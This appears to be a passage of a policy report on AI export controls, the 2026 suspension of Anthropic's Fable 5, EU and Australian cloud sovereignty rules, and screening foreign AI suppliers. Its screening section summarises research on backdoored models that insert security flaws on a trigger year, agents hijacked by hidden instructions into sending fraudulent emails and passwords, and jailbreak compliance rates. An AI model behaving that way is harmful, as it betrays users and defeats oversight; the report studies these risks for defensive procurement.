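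Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The letter had given no specific details of the national security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a weakness. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and said users could get the same results from other public models without bypassing a safeguard. No tester had found a "universal" method, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that if every narrow weakness justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release anything new.

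Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set out in statute that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The company's later tests give the first objection considerable support, although the company was judging its own product. It found that several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had. If the tests are right, a foreign adversary could already have obtained the reported results without Fable 5, and officials would have learned this by checking foreign availability before issuing the order. But the tests cannot show what else the weakness might have exposed. The government could reasonably have wanted a few days to investigate that, though it could have asked for the time without barring every foreigner from the model.

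The restrictions ended in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The order takes effect and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved on 26 June. That approval was easier to carry out than the original order because it named organisations instead of barring nationalities. A developer can check a customer against a list of a hundred names, but it cannot check the citizenship of the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's account, had access to Fable 5.

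To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The finding about the old safeguards is surprising because their weakness had prompted the order.

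Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The formal restriction lasted 18 days, but the government's influence over who could use Mythos 5 lasted longer. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with officials on when other Glasswing members, at home and abroad, would get the model.

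One of Anthropic's proposals could make future orders more precise. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company began drafting a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. The scale has four criteria: how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If governments adopted such a scale and had independent testers apply it, they could state in advance what score would justify suspending a model.

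The order's legal basis was the weakest part of the case. Anthropic reported only that the government had cited "national security authorities". BIS had long held that using software on an American server was not an export, and the Diffusion Rule had not restricted such use. A company reading the published rules carefully on 11 June would have had little reason to expect the order of 12 June. The government may well have had the power to issue the order, but it had not explained when it would use that power.

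Unexplained orders also invite suspicion about motives. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove adds, citing Politico, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but written reasons would have made it easier to rule that out. Officials could have given those reasons to the company in confidence if publishing them would have helped attackers.

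A better order would have named the capability that worried the government and explained why the risk could not wait. It would have included an eligibility test that the developer could apply, such as a list of approved organisations, and would have lapsed on a set date unless officials renewed it. If the danger is immediate, a full shutdown may still be the safest choice, but the government should order it openly so that customers know why they have lost the service and officials have to justify all the harm it causes.

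### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The next major change came on 16 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy. The rule took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments.

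The rule controls the chips, not the rental service, so BIS did not have to abandon its old position entirely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP, counted across all data centres linked to work as one.

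12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

Suppose a Malaysian data centre owns 2,000 H200s and rents 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Renting the subsidiary another 400 would raise the total to 14.2 million, and the operator would need a licence even though the customer is in Singapore. This applies even if the operator originally bought the chips for local customers, because the rule also covers later changes in use.

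A cluster at the 760-chip threshold could train DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in about four months, at the 400 trillion useful operations per second assumed earlier for each chip, though Moonshot's and Z.AI's newest models are much larger. A Chinese company could also rent several clusters in unlinked data centres. That would be awkward for one big training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results, but practical for answering customers' requests, since separate sites can handle separate customers. The rule is therefore better suited to slowing the training of frontier models than to stopping Chinese companies from running them abroad.

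It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places that need a licence for advanced chips, because BIS saw a high risk of diversion to China from there. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Systems that recommend products or videos to online shoppers and social media users, which have little to do with frontier AI, are also exempt. These added licence requirements apply to five countries, compared with most of the world under the Diffusion Rule.

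The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, so the weights of a closed American model no longer have their own entry on the export control list. Yet a rival would gain more from obtaining those weights than from obtaining many of the chips that are listed. This gap may matter little while developers keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, but it would matter if one of them stored a frontier model in a poorly protected data centre abroad.

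Companies had little time to prepare. BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a fair complaint if officials now treat those rentals as suspect.

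The rule is also unusual in that, according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Even so, the legal basis is far clearer than it was in June, because anyone can read the text, find the threshold and dispute it.

Enforcement depends on what data-centre operators know about their customers, because an intermediary can rent chips in its own name and pass the computing time on. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese group Alibaba. BIS cannot inspect every data centre in Southeast Asia, so it is also putting pressure on governments. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Stan.

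### Early effects on Chinese developers

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. That forecast, made a week after the rule took effect, is for a complete cut-off, whereas the rule allows licences and small rentals. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

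The rule cannot explain the whole delay, because Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This can transfer some of the stronger model's skill abroad through remote use, even if its weights never leave the country. So far, developers' own defences have done more than export law to limit this.

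Chinese developers are also finding ways to use less computing. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times larger. If independent tests confirm this, it will offset some of the rule's effect.

If Moonshot released models less often, closed models would have a longer lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. If every Moonshot release arrived with the same lag and nobody else published a better open model, the lag would grow to roughly 250 days just before the next release on a six-month cycle, and about 430 days on a twelve-month one. The second figure is almost certainly too high, because other developers would publish better open models in the meantime. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind in early December. Washington can slow Chinese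 developers by restricting chips, but anyone in China can download the weights of an American open model like Ergo, which limits how far behind Chinese users can fall.

### China's own controls

China's commerce and science ministries also keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 they added several kinds of AI to the licensed category, including systems that recommend content by analysing users' data, and interactive interfaces such as speech recognition. The American government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, and the change gave the Chinese government a say in whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules.

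Chinese law defines technology exports broadly to include selling a patent, licensing know-how and providing technical services, so a company can need permission even when it ships no goods. But the 2020 entries describe particular functions and do not name general-purpose language models. They give the government considerable room to decide case by case, which helps it bargain over a deal such as TikTok's but makes it hard for a foreign buyer to know in advance what it may acquire.

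The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing some of the world's best open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A foreign ministry that depends on such models should treat their continued release as a policy that Beijing could change. A new Chinese rule could deny the ministry the next version and the fixes and improvements in it.

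## Deciding which uses need onshore or allied supply

For a country that buys most of its AI, another government's export controls are a supply risk. The buyer can reduce that risk by changing where the AI runs, who operates it and who holds the model weights. But each change adds expense or reduces capability, and none removes every danger, so it makes sense to choose separately for each use.

### The supply options

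A buyer has four main worries. Outsiders may see its data, a foreign court or ministry may order the supplier to hand the data over, the service may stop, or it may keep running without new versions or fixes.

The cheapest option is usually to send requests to a foreign developer's service hosted abroad. The buyer needs no data centre and gets new models as soon as they come out. But the data leaves the country, the developer's government can demand it, and the service can end overnight, as it did for users of Fable 5.

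Large cloud companies also offer such services from data centres inside the customer's country. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes stored files unreadable to Microsoft. The keys protect less while a model is answering a question, because the model needs readable text. Some chips can shield the text from the cloud company during that step, a technique called confidential computing, but neither this nor holding the keys prevents a shutdown.

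For secret work, Amazon, Google and Microsoft build isolated onshore sites that are disconnected from the companies' worldwide networks and sometimes from the internet. Local staff with security clearance manage them. An isolated site should survive a sudden cut-off because the foreign head office can't reach its machines to switch them off. It would do less well in a long dispute, since patches, spare parts and new models still come from the foreign company. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these sites are.

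A government can instead hold the weights on its own machines, either by downloading an open-weight model or by persuading a developer to deliver a closed one. Nobody abroad can then see the requests or stop the copy from running, but the developer can still refuse to supply the next version. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset". The depreciation is limited because open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only a few months. A government that lost its supplier could soon download a model as good as its ageing copy, as long as somebody kept publishing open-weight models.

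Another option is a cloud service that a domestic company runs on foreign technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, uses Google's cloud technology. Bleu, a joint venture between Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. An American court has much less power over these companies than over a French branch of Google. But Google and Microsoft still write the software, so a ban on updates would gradually weaken both services. A ministry has less control over a domestic cloud company than over its own machines, but the company can serve far more offices.

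Running a domestic model on a domestic cloud also gives a country a domestic source of updates. Outside the United States and China, such a model will usually be less capable than frontier models, and whether it is worth its cost is a separate question.

| Option | Outsiders seeing data | Foreign orders for data | Shutdown | Loss of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service used remotely | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
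| Same service in a domestic region | Partly protected | Mostly exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Foreign operator on isolated onshore sites | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected | Exposed |
| Weights on the government's own machines | Protected | Protected | Protected | Exposed |
| Domestic operator with foreign software | Protected | Mostly protected | Partly protected | Exposed |
| Domestic model on a domestic cloud | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected while the developer keeps up |

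"Protected" here assumes competent security, since hackers can break into domestic data centres too. Nearly every country imports its AI chips, so a long embargo would eventually affect all six options.

### How the EU scores cloud suppliers

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is a method for comparing bidders when EU institutions buy cloud services. It breaks sovereignty into eight objectives.

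| Objective | What evaluators look at, for example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Whether owners, funders and decision-makers are in the EU | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign laws that reach data held in Europe | 10% |
| Data and AI | Who controls the encryption keys, and who develops and hosts the models | 10% |
| Operational | Whether EU staff could run the service without a foreign vendor | 15% |
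| Supply chain | Where the hardware and software come from | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards, and rights to inspect and change the software | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Whether monitoring and patching are under EU control | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy use and reuse of hardware | 5% |

Evaluators first give the bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each objective. SEAL-0 means exclusive foreign control under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends on foreign suppliers in important ways. At SEAL-3, foreign parties have only marginal control. SEAL-4 means complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies, so an AI service running on Nvidia chips is very unlikely to reach it. The buyer sets a minimum level for every objective and rejects any bid that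 misses one.

The remaining bids get an overall score, which counts towards the quality mark:

sovereignty score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

The minimum levels matter more than the score. Suppose one bidder earns full marks for everything except legal sovereignty, where it earns none, and so scores 90 per cent. A second bidder has no legal exposure but relies on foreign parts and software, so it earns a quarter of the supply-chain points and half of the technology points. It scores 100 − 15 − 7.5 = 77.5 per cent. The score alone would favour the first bidder, even though a foreign court can reach its data, but a minimum of SEAL-2 for the legal objective would already have excluded it. The Commission gave legal sovereignty a low weight because its tender had other legal safeguards. A ministry that copies the weights without those safeguards could buy a service that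 is exposed to foreign courts.

The Commission used the method to award a €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026. The overall score drew on 48 criteria, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). BlackBerry, which sells products in this market, says in its *Sovereignty Effective Assurance Levels explainer* that most of the winners were at SEAL-3 and that the minimum levels mostly determined how bidders were sorted.

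France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, runs a pass-or-fail scheme called SecNumCloud. To qualify, a provider must keep data under European law, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent individually or 39 per cent together. S3NS and Bleu have both sought to qualify. A qualified service can still run on American software, so SecNumCloud protects data from foreign courts much better than it ensures that a service stays up to date during a long dispute.

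### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU may soon extend this approach to public bodies in every member state. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. The Commission's reason for the proposal is that three non-European companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022. The new levels are separate from the SEAL scale, so a SEAL-3 service would not automatically qualify for level 3.

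| Level | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Equipment and customer data stay in the EU unless the buyer asks otherwise |
| 2 | Yes, if its parent and home country cannot read the data, disrupt the service or impose their sanctions | Staff work in the EU; a plan exists for replacing foreign software |
| 3 | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Staff are EU citizens |
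| 4 | No | No foreign company effectively controls the software |

Providers could assess themselves for level 1 but would need an outside audit for the others. Each member state would decide which public activities need levels 2 to 4 by considering how sensitive the data is and what harm unlawful foreign access or an interruption would do. All other public activities would need level 1. A buyer could make an exception if no recognised service was suitable or the cost was disproportionate.

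The exception at level 3 amounts to a legal definition of allied supply. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an approved country must have an EU decision that its privacy law is adequate, keep its cloud market open to EU companies, and be unable to force providers to degrade or disrupt a service. The last condition is a good test for any government choosing allies to buy from. The United States would struggle to pass it after the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

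*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a critique by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), estimates that about 70 per cent of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, and argues that even level 2 leaves room for American cloud companies. Whether it does depends on how strict the auditors are. At level 2, a foreign-owned provider must show that its home country can't disrupt the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight orders to disrupt service in court, but that doesn't meet the requirement because they might lose. A strict auditor could fail both companies, while a lenient one might accept the promises along with some technical measures.

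Irion also objects that the criteria exclude hardware. A European company could reach level 4 with a data centre full of American chips. The exclusion is practical, since almost no AI service could pass otherwise, but it means level 4 doesn't guarantee independence. The criteria cover software but don't mention model weights, so a ministry can't tell whether a service that runs a downloaded American or Chinese model would qualify for level 4.

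The proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) noted that several EU organisations supported the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, complained that it was discriminatory. After adoption, member states would have a year to assess their activities and up to another year to move a service to a different provider. Governments that need protection before about 2029 will have to write their own requirements into contracts.

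### Australia's GovAI and Top Secret cloud

Australia's GovAI shows how a government can bring AI onshore and still leave a foreign company in control of it. The Department of Finance runs GovAI, which gives public servants a chat assistant and lets agencies connect their own software to approved models through a gateway. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports that every model behind the chat assistant must run and process data in Australia, though the department is open to offshore models for the gateway. The department also promises not to train AI models on what staff type or upload.

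These rules protect well against data exposure but much less against a shutdown, because the platform runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The data centres are in Australia, but Merchant points out that American companies own the computing equipment and make the operating decisions. The Australian government could use its contracts and Australian law to resist an American order, but it might not succeed.

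GovAI does protect agencies against the loss of a single developer. It offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, among others. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools*, part of the government's plan for AI in the public service, describes this variety as a way to avoid depending on one vendor. If Anthropic withdrew, an agency could switch to Mistral. But if the US government ordered Amazon and Microsoft to suspend the platform, agencies would lose access to the French models on it too. A buyer therefore needs to count substitutes for the model and the cloud separately.

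Onshore hosting can also mean older models. GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* warns agencies that the latest versions may be delayed because the Australian-hosted models depend on specific agreements. This delay matters more for network defence than for most office work, where its effect is small.

The Australian government has committed A$2 billion to its Top Secret cloud, which should open in 2027. Amazon's cloud division will operate it. Merchant notes that no other platform exists at that classification, so the government would have no ready fallback if the relationship with Amazon broke down. The platform's isolation should prevent an abrupt remote shutdown, and an Australian service of the same quality would be slow and expensive to build. It would still be sensible to keep the few functions that can't stop, and a copy of their data, on machines that Australian officials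 can run without Amazon.

Private projects can also seem more independent than they are. The Australian data-centre company NEXTDC has a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI, but Microsoft's cloud will deliver the models, so NEXTDC will own the building but not control the service inside it.

### A decision procedure

An official can settle most cases by asking how sensitive the data is, how long the work could go on without the tool, and how good the model has to be.

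The sensitivity of the data sets the minimum control a government needs over each use. Routine text can go to a remote foreign service. Personal records should at least stay in the country, and they need a domestic operator or the government's own machines if handing them over under a lawful foreign demand would do serious harm. Information that could damage national security if disclosed belongs at isolated sites or on government machines.

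Many rules consider only how sensitive the data is. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* describes guidance from Australia's Department of Finance under which the classification of the data, not the task, determines which AI tool staff may use. This is a sound way to protect confidentiality, but it doesn't address interruptions to service. A hospital's triage software and a ten-year study of the same patients use equally sensitive records, but only the triage software must be available at all times.

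The tolerable outage is how long a tool can be unavailable before serious harm results. Officials should compare it with the time needed to replace the tool, which they already estimated when scoring its sensitivity. If replacement takes longer than the tolerable outage, the service must either survive a cut-off or have a tested standby. An order that cuts off the tool must not be able to cut off the standby too.

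How much control the buyer can have over supply depends on the capability it needs. If an open-weight model is good enough, the government can hold the weights and choose who runs them. If the job needs frontier AI, the buyer may have to rely on one of a few foreign companies and keep a weaker model in reserve. When several options meet the requirements, the cheapest is the right choice. When none does, officials can remove the sensitive data, keep a manual procedure ready, or ask a minister to accept the remaining risk openly.

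The supplier's nationality is the last consideration, subject to any bans on particular companies. Any seller will do for work that involves routine data and can wait. For other work, an allied supplier is safer than one whose government might read the data or cut the service during a conflict. But allied governments can also cut the service, and the June 2026 order applied to allied citizens too. Two suppliers under different allied governments are therefore better than two under the same one.

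### Three uses

The illustrative answers below cover a ministry that wants AI to draft letters, a health service that wants it for hospital triage, and a security agency that wants it to scan classified networks for flaws.

| | Drafting letters | Hospital triage | Scanning classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Routine correspondence | Health records | Secret network plans and unrepaired flaws |
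| Tolerable outage | Weeks | One day | A few days |
| Capability needed | Current AI | A stable, clinically tested model | As close to the frontier as possible |
| Supply | Any approved seller | Onshore, with a standby or a domestic operator | Isolated onshore site, with weights from an ally |

The ministry would gain very little by paying extra for a domestic operator to draft its letters, because dozens of products can draft them and staff can write their own if the service stops. It should still check suppliers, as Australia does. iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* describes a list of about 18 approved suppliers that agencies may use for ordinary official information without further vetting. A letter that discusses someone's illness or tax debt is more sensitive, so the ministry would need to send it through a domestic region or remove the personal details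 first.

Triage software suggests how urgently a clinician should see each patient. Nurses can triage without it, but after a day or so of an outage, the extra work would lengthen waits and could harm patients. The software doesn't need the newest model. A hospital has to test each new version before trusting it with patients, so it may prefer one that stays the same for a year, and losing updates would matter less to it than to a network defender. The health service could pay a domestic operator to run a model whose weights it holds. If it has judged the risk of a foreign demand for its records acceptable, it could instead use a foreign service hosted in a domestic region and keep another model on standby. It can then choose between the two options on cost.

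Scanning classified networks is the hardest case because it needs both the most secrecy and the most capability. A list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker, so the agency can't send requests to a developer's ordinary service. But an old model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer one finds. The best arrangement is for an allied developer to deliver the weights of a closed frontier model to an isolated government site, with new versions several times a year. The agency can't impose this and would have to negotiate it. As a fallback, it could keep an open-weight model and accept a lag of several months in cyber skills. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the agency would need to screen those before using them on a classified network.

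### What onshore supply is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign service in a domestic region costs €4 million a year for the triage system and a domestic operator costs €7 million, a premium of €3 million. Keeping a tested standby alongside the foreign service would add only €1 million. The chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year. The health service would need 90 days to buy, test and install a replacement if it had not prepared, but one day if it had a standby. Each day without the software costs €500,000 in extra staff, longer waits and harm to patients.

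expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off × days without service × loss per day

For the unprepared health service, this is 0.05 × 90 × €500,000 = €2.25 million. The calculation leaves out ordinary technical failures, which can affect any supplier.

| Arrangement | Extra yearly price | Expected yearly loss from a cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service only | €0 | €2.25 million | €2.25 million |
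| Foreign service with a standby | €1 million | €0.025 million | €1.025 million |
| Domestic operator | €3 million | €0 | €3 million |

The domestic operator costs more than the loss it prevents. It would be worthwhile, compared with doing nothing, only if the annual chance of a cut-off rose above 6.7 per cent, or about once in 15 years. On these figures the standby would always be cheaper, because even if a cut-off were certain every year, it would cost €1.5 million in total, half the domestic operator's premium. The health service might still choose the domestic operator to keep patients' records away from foreign courts, but it should then justify the extra cost on those grounds.

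The result depends heavily on how long a cut-off lasts. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. If the health service could count on getting its supplier back that soon, the expected loss without a standby would fall to €475,000 a year, less than the standby costs. Officials could still require a standby on the grounds that hospitals must not go more than a day without the software. That limit is meant to prevent rare disasters whose losses look affordable when averaged over many years.

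A calculation for one service can also understate the danger. The same order could stop hospital triage, tax processing and police systems at once, and their managers would all compete for the same engineers and spare chips. If that extended the 90 days to 270, the expected loss for triage alone would be €6.75 million a year, more than twice the premium for a domestic operator. A finance ministry should calculate the expected loss for each service and for all the services that share a supplier. The combined loss may justify a common standby that no single hospital or agency would pay for.

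## Screening suppliers and models before buying

Many firms sell current AI, so a government loses little by refusing to buy from one of them. Screening therefore has fewer drawbacks for office software than for frontier models, where a ministry that rejects a supplier may have no alternative. Officials still need to know what harm they expect, because some remedies prevent one kind of harm but not another.

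### Four risks

A foreign developer receives every request sent to its service, including any attached files, and its government may be able to demand this data.

A model may also contain behaviour that its buyer didn't ask for and won't notice in ordinary use. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2024 by training a model to write sound code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Such behaviour can also arise by accident. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found severe flaws in about 19 per cent of the code that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for neutral requests, and in about 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial site in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of political training than sabotage.

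Political bias is easier to notice. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. The resulting bias matters a great deal in a history tutor for schools but hardly at all in a tool that writes spreadsheet formulas.

Finally, the developer or its government may withdraw support, by ending the service or by not releasing new versions.

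Running a foreign open-weight model on the buyer's own machines deals with only some of this.

| Risk | Developer's own service | Weights on the buyer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | Happens with every request | Removed, unless other software connects to the outside |
| Hidden behaviour | Remains | Remains |
| Political bias | Remains, and the developer can add filters | Remains in the weights; retraining can reduce it |
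| Withdrawal of support | The service can stop | The copy keeps running, but new versions may not come |

A model's weights are only numbers and can't open an internet connection, but the software around them can. So can an AI agent, which is a model with tools for tasks such as browsing or sending email. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page could send files to a stranger even if the model runs on the ministry's own premises.

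In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, giving foreign buyers a better idea of how it might withdraw support (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts anything already published and remote access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, adds that Beijing could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities.

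Kimi K3.1 Pro is above that size. Moonshot AI published its weights during the public consultation, so existing copies are unaffected, but its successor might need a licence. The draft would still allow hosted access, which exposes a buyer's data, but could restrict the supply of downloadable weights, which buyers can run on their own systems to protect that data.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments began restricting DeepSeek, the developer of R1, within weeks of that model's release in January 2025. These are some of the main measures.

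| Government | Date | Scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of data on anyone in Italy | Inadequate answers about privacy |
| Taiwan | From January 2025 | Government agencies | Leaks of information to China |
| Australia | February 2025 | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on federal government systems | Extensive data collection, and exposure to a foreign government's orders |
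| South Korea | February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | Breaches of privacy law |
| Czechia | July 2025 | State administration | Possible access to data by Chinese authorities |
| United States | Order in July 2026, published in October | Federal civilian agencies, including third-party services built on DeepSeek | Possible transfer of sensitive data to China |

Italy and South Korea used privacy law to protect the whole public, and South Korea allowed downloads again once DeepSeek changed its practices. The other governments in the table restricted only official use.

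The American order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems came late but reaches further into the supply chain. The Department of Homeland Security made it public on 19 October, about three months after issuing it, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports the concern about data. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that agencies will struggle to track products that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models. Private users may keep using DeepSeek.

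All six governments cited concerns about data, which justify banning DeepSeek's app and online service. Those concerns are a weak argument against using the model through an American company that runs the weights on American servers, because requests to that company never reach China. A government can still defend the wider ban on the grounds that it is simpler to enforce, since nobody has to inspect each installation, and that any hidden behaviour in the model remains when it runs on domestic machines. But officials who rely on the second argument should say so and produce evidence from tests of the model.

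### What the American tests found

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises such evidence from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

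The most important result for a government buyer concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. This weakness remains when a ministry runs the weights itself.

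When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This matters more for a public chatbot than for a tool that only trusted staff can use. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Buyers can't work out from that ratio how often this happens, so a school or broadcaster would need to test the model on questions of its own.

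The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. In CAISI's later tests, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 also trailed the strongest closed models.

CAISI's choice of comparisons warrants some caution because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Commerce Secretary used the release to declare that "American AI dominates". Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and rerun the public benchmarks, but outsiders can't check the private benchmarks. The 2025 results are also too old to settle whether to buy a 2026 model, although Britain's AISI found that the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals were easy to get past too.

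### Price, quality and an American alternative

Buyers have kept choosing Chinese models anyway. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent in 2025. AsiaOne attributes the wider spread of Chinese models abroad to lower prices and improving capabilities.

Official tests give different results on the price advantage because they compare different products. CAISI found an American model that cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 for similar performance, while AISI found that V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper per task than Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A ministry should therefore compare the cheapest model from each supplier that can do the job. If it runs the weights itself, it also has to count its own spending on chips, electricity and staff, which advertised prices for an online service don't reflect.

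A low price can also hide the cost of weak security. Suppose an office gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month, and 10 of them contain a malicious instruction. Suppose also that an American model follows 5 per cent of these instructions and a Chinese model follows 60 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the 60 per cent is that figure multiplied by CAISI's ratio of 12.

American model: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 hijackings a month

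Chinese model: 10 × 0.60 = 6 hijackings a month

If the Chinese model saves $1 a task, the office saves $10,000 a month but has 5.5 more hijackings. The saving is worthwhile only if a hijacking costs less than about $1,800 on average, which is unlikely if the agent can reach personnel files. A drafting assistant with no tools can't send data anywhere, so the office would keep most of the saving for that use.

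Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released in December 2026, gives buyers an American alternative. It is about 12 weeks behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, according to Raschka's figures. That gap matters little for drafting letters but could matter for programming.

Ergo avoids Chinese political training and Chinese export licences. But its later versions would depend on Amazon and American policy, so a European ministry would still rely on a foreign source, though a friendlier one. CAISI's good results for American frontier models don't apply to Ergo, which needs its own hijacking tests.

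### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may also exclude a domestic supplier. In March 2026 the US Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's Claude models.

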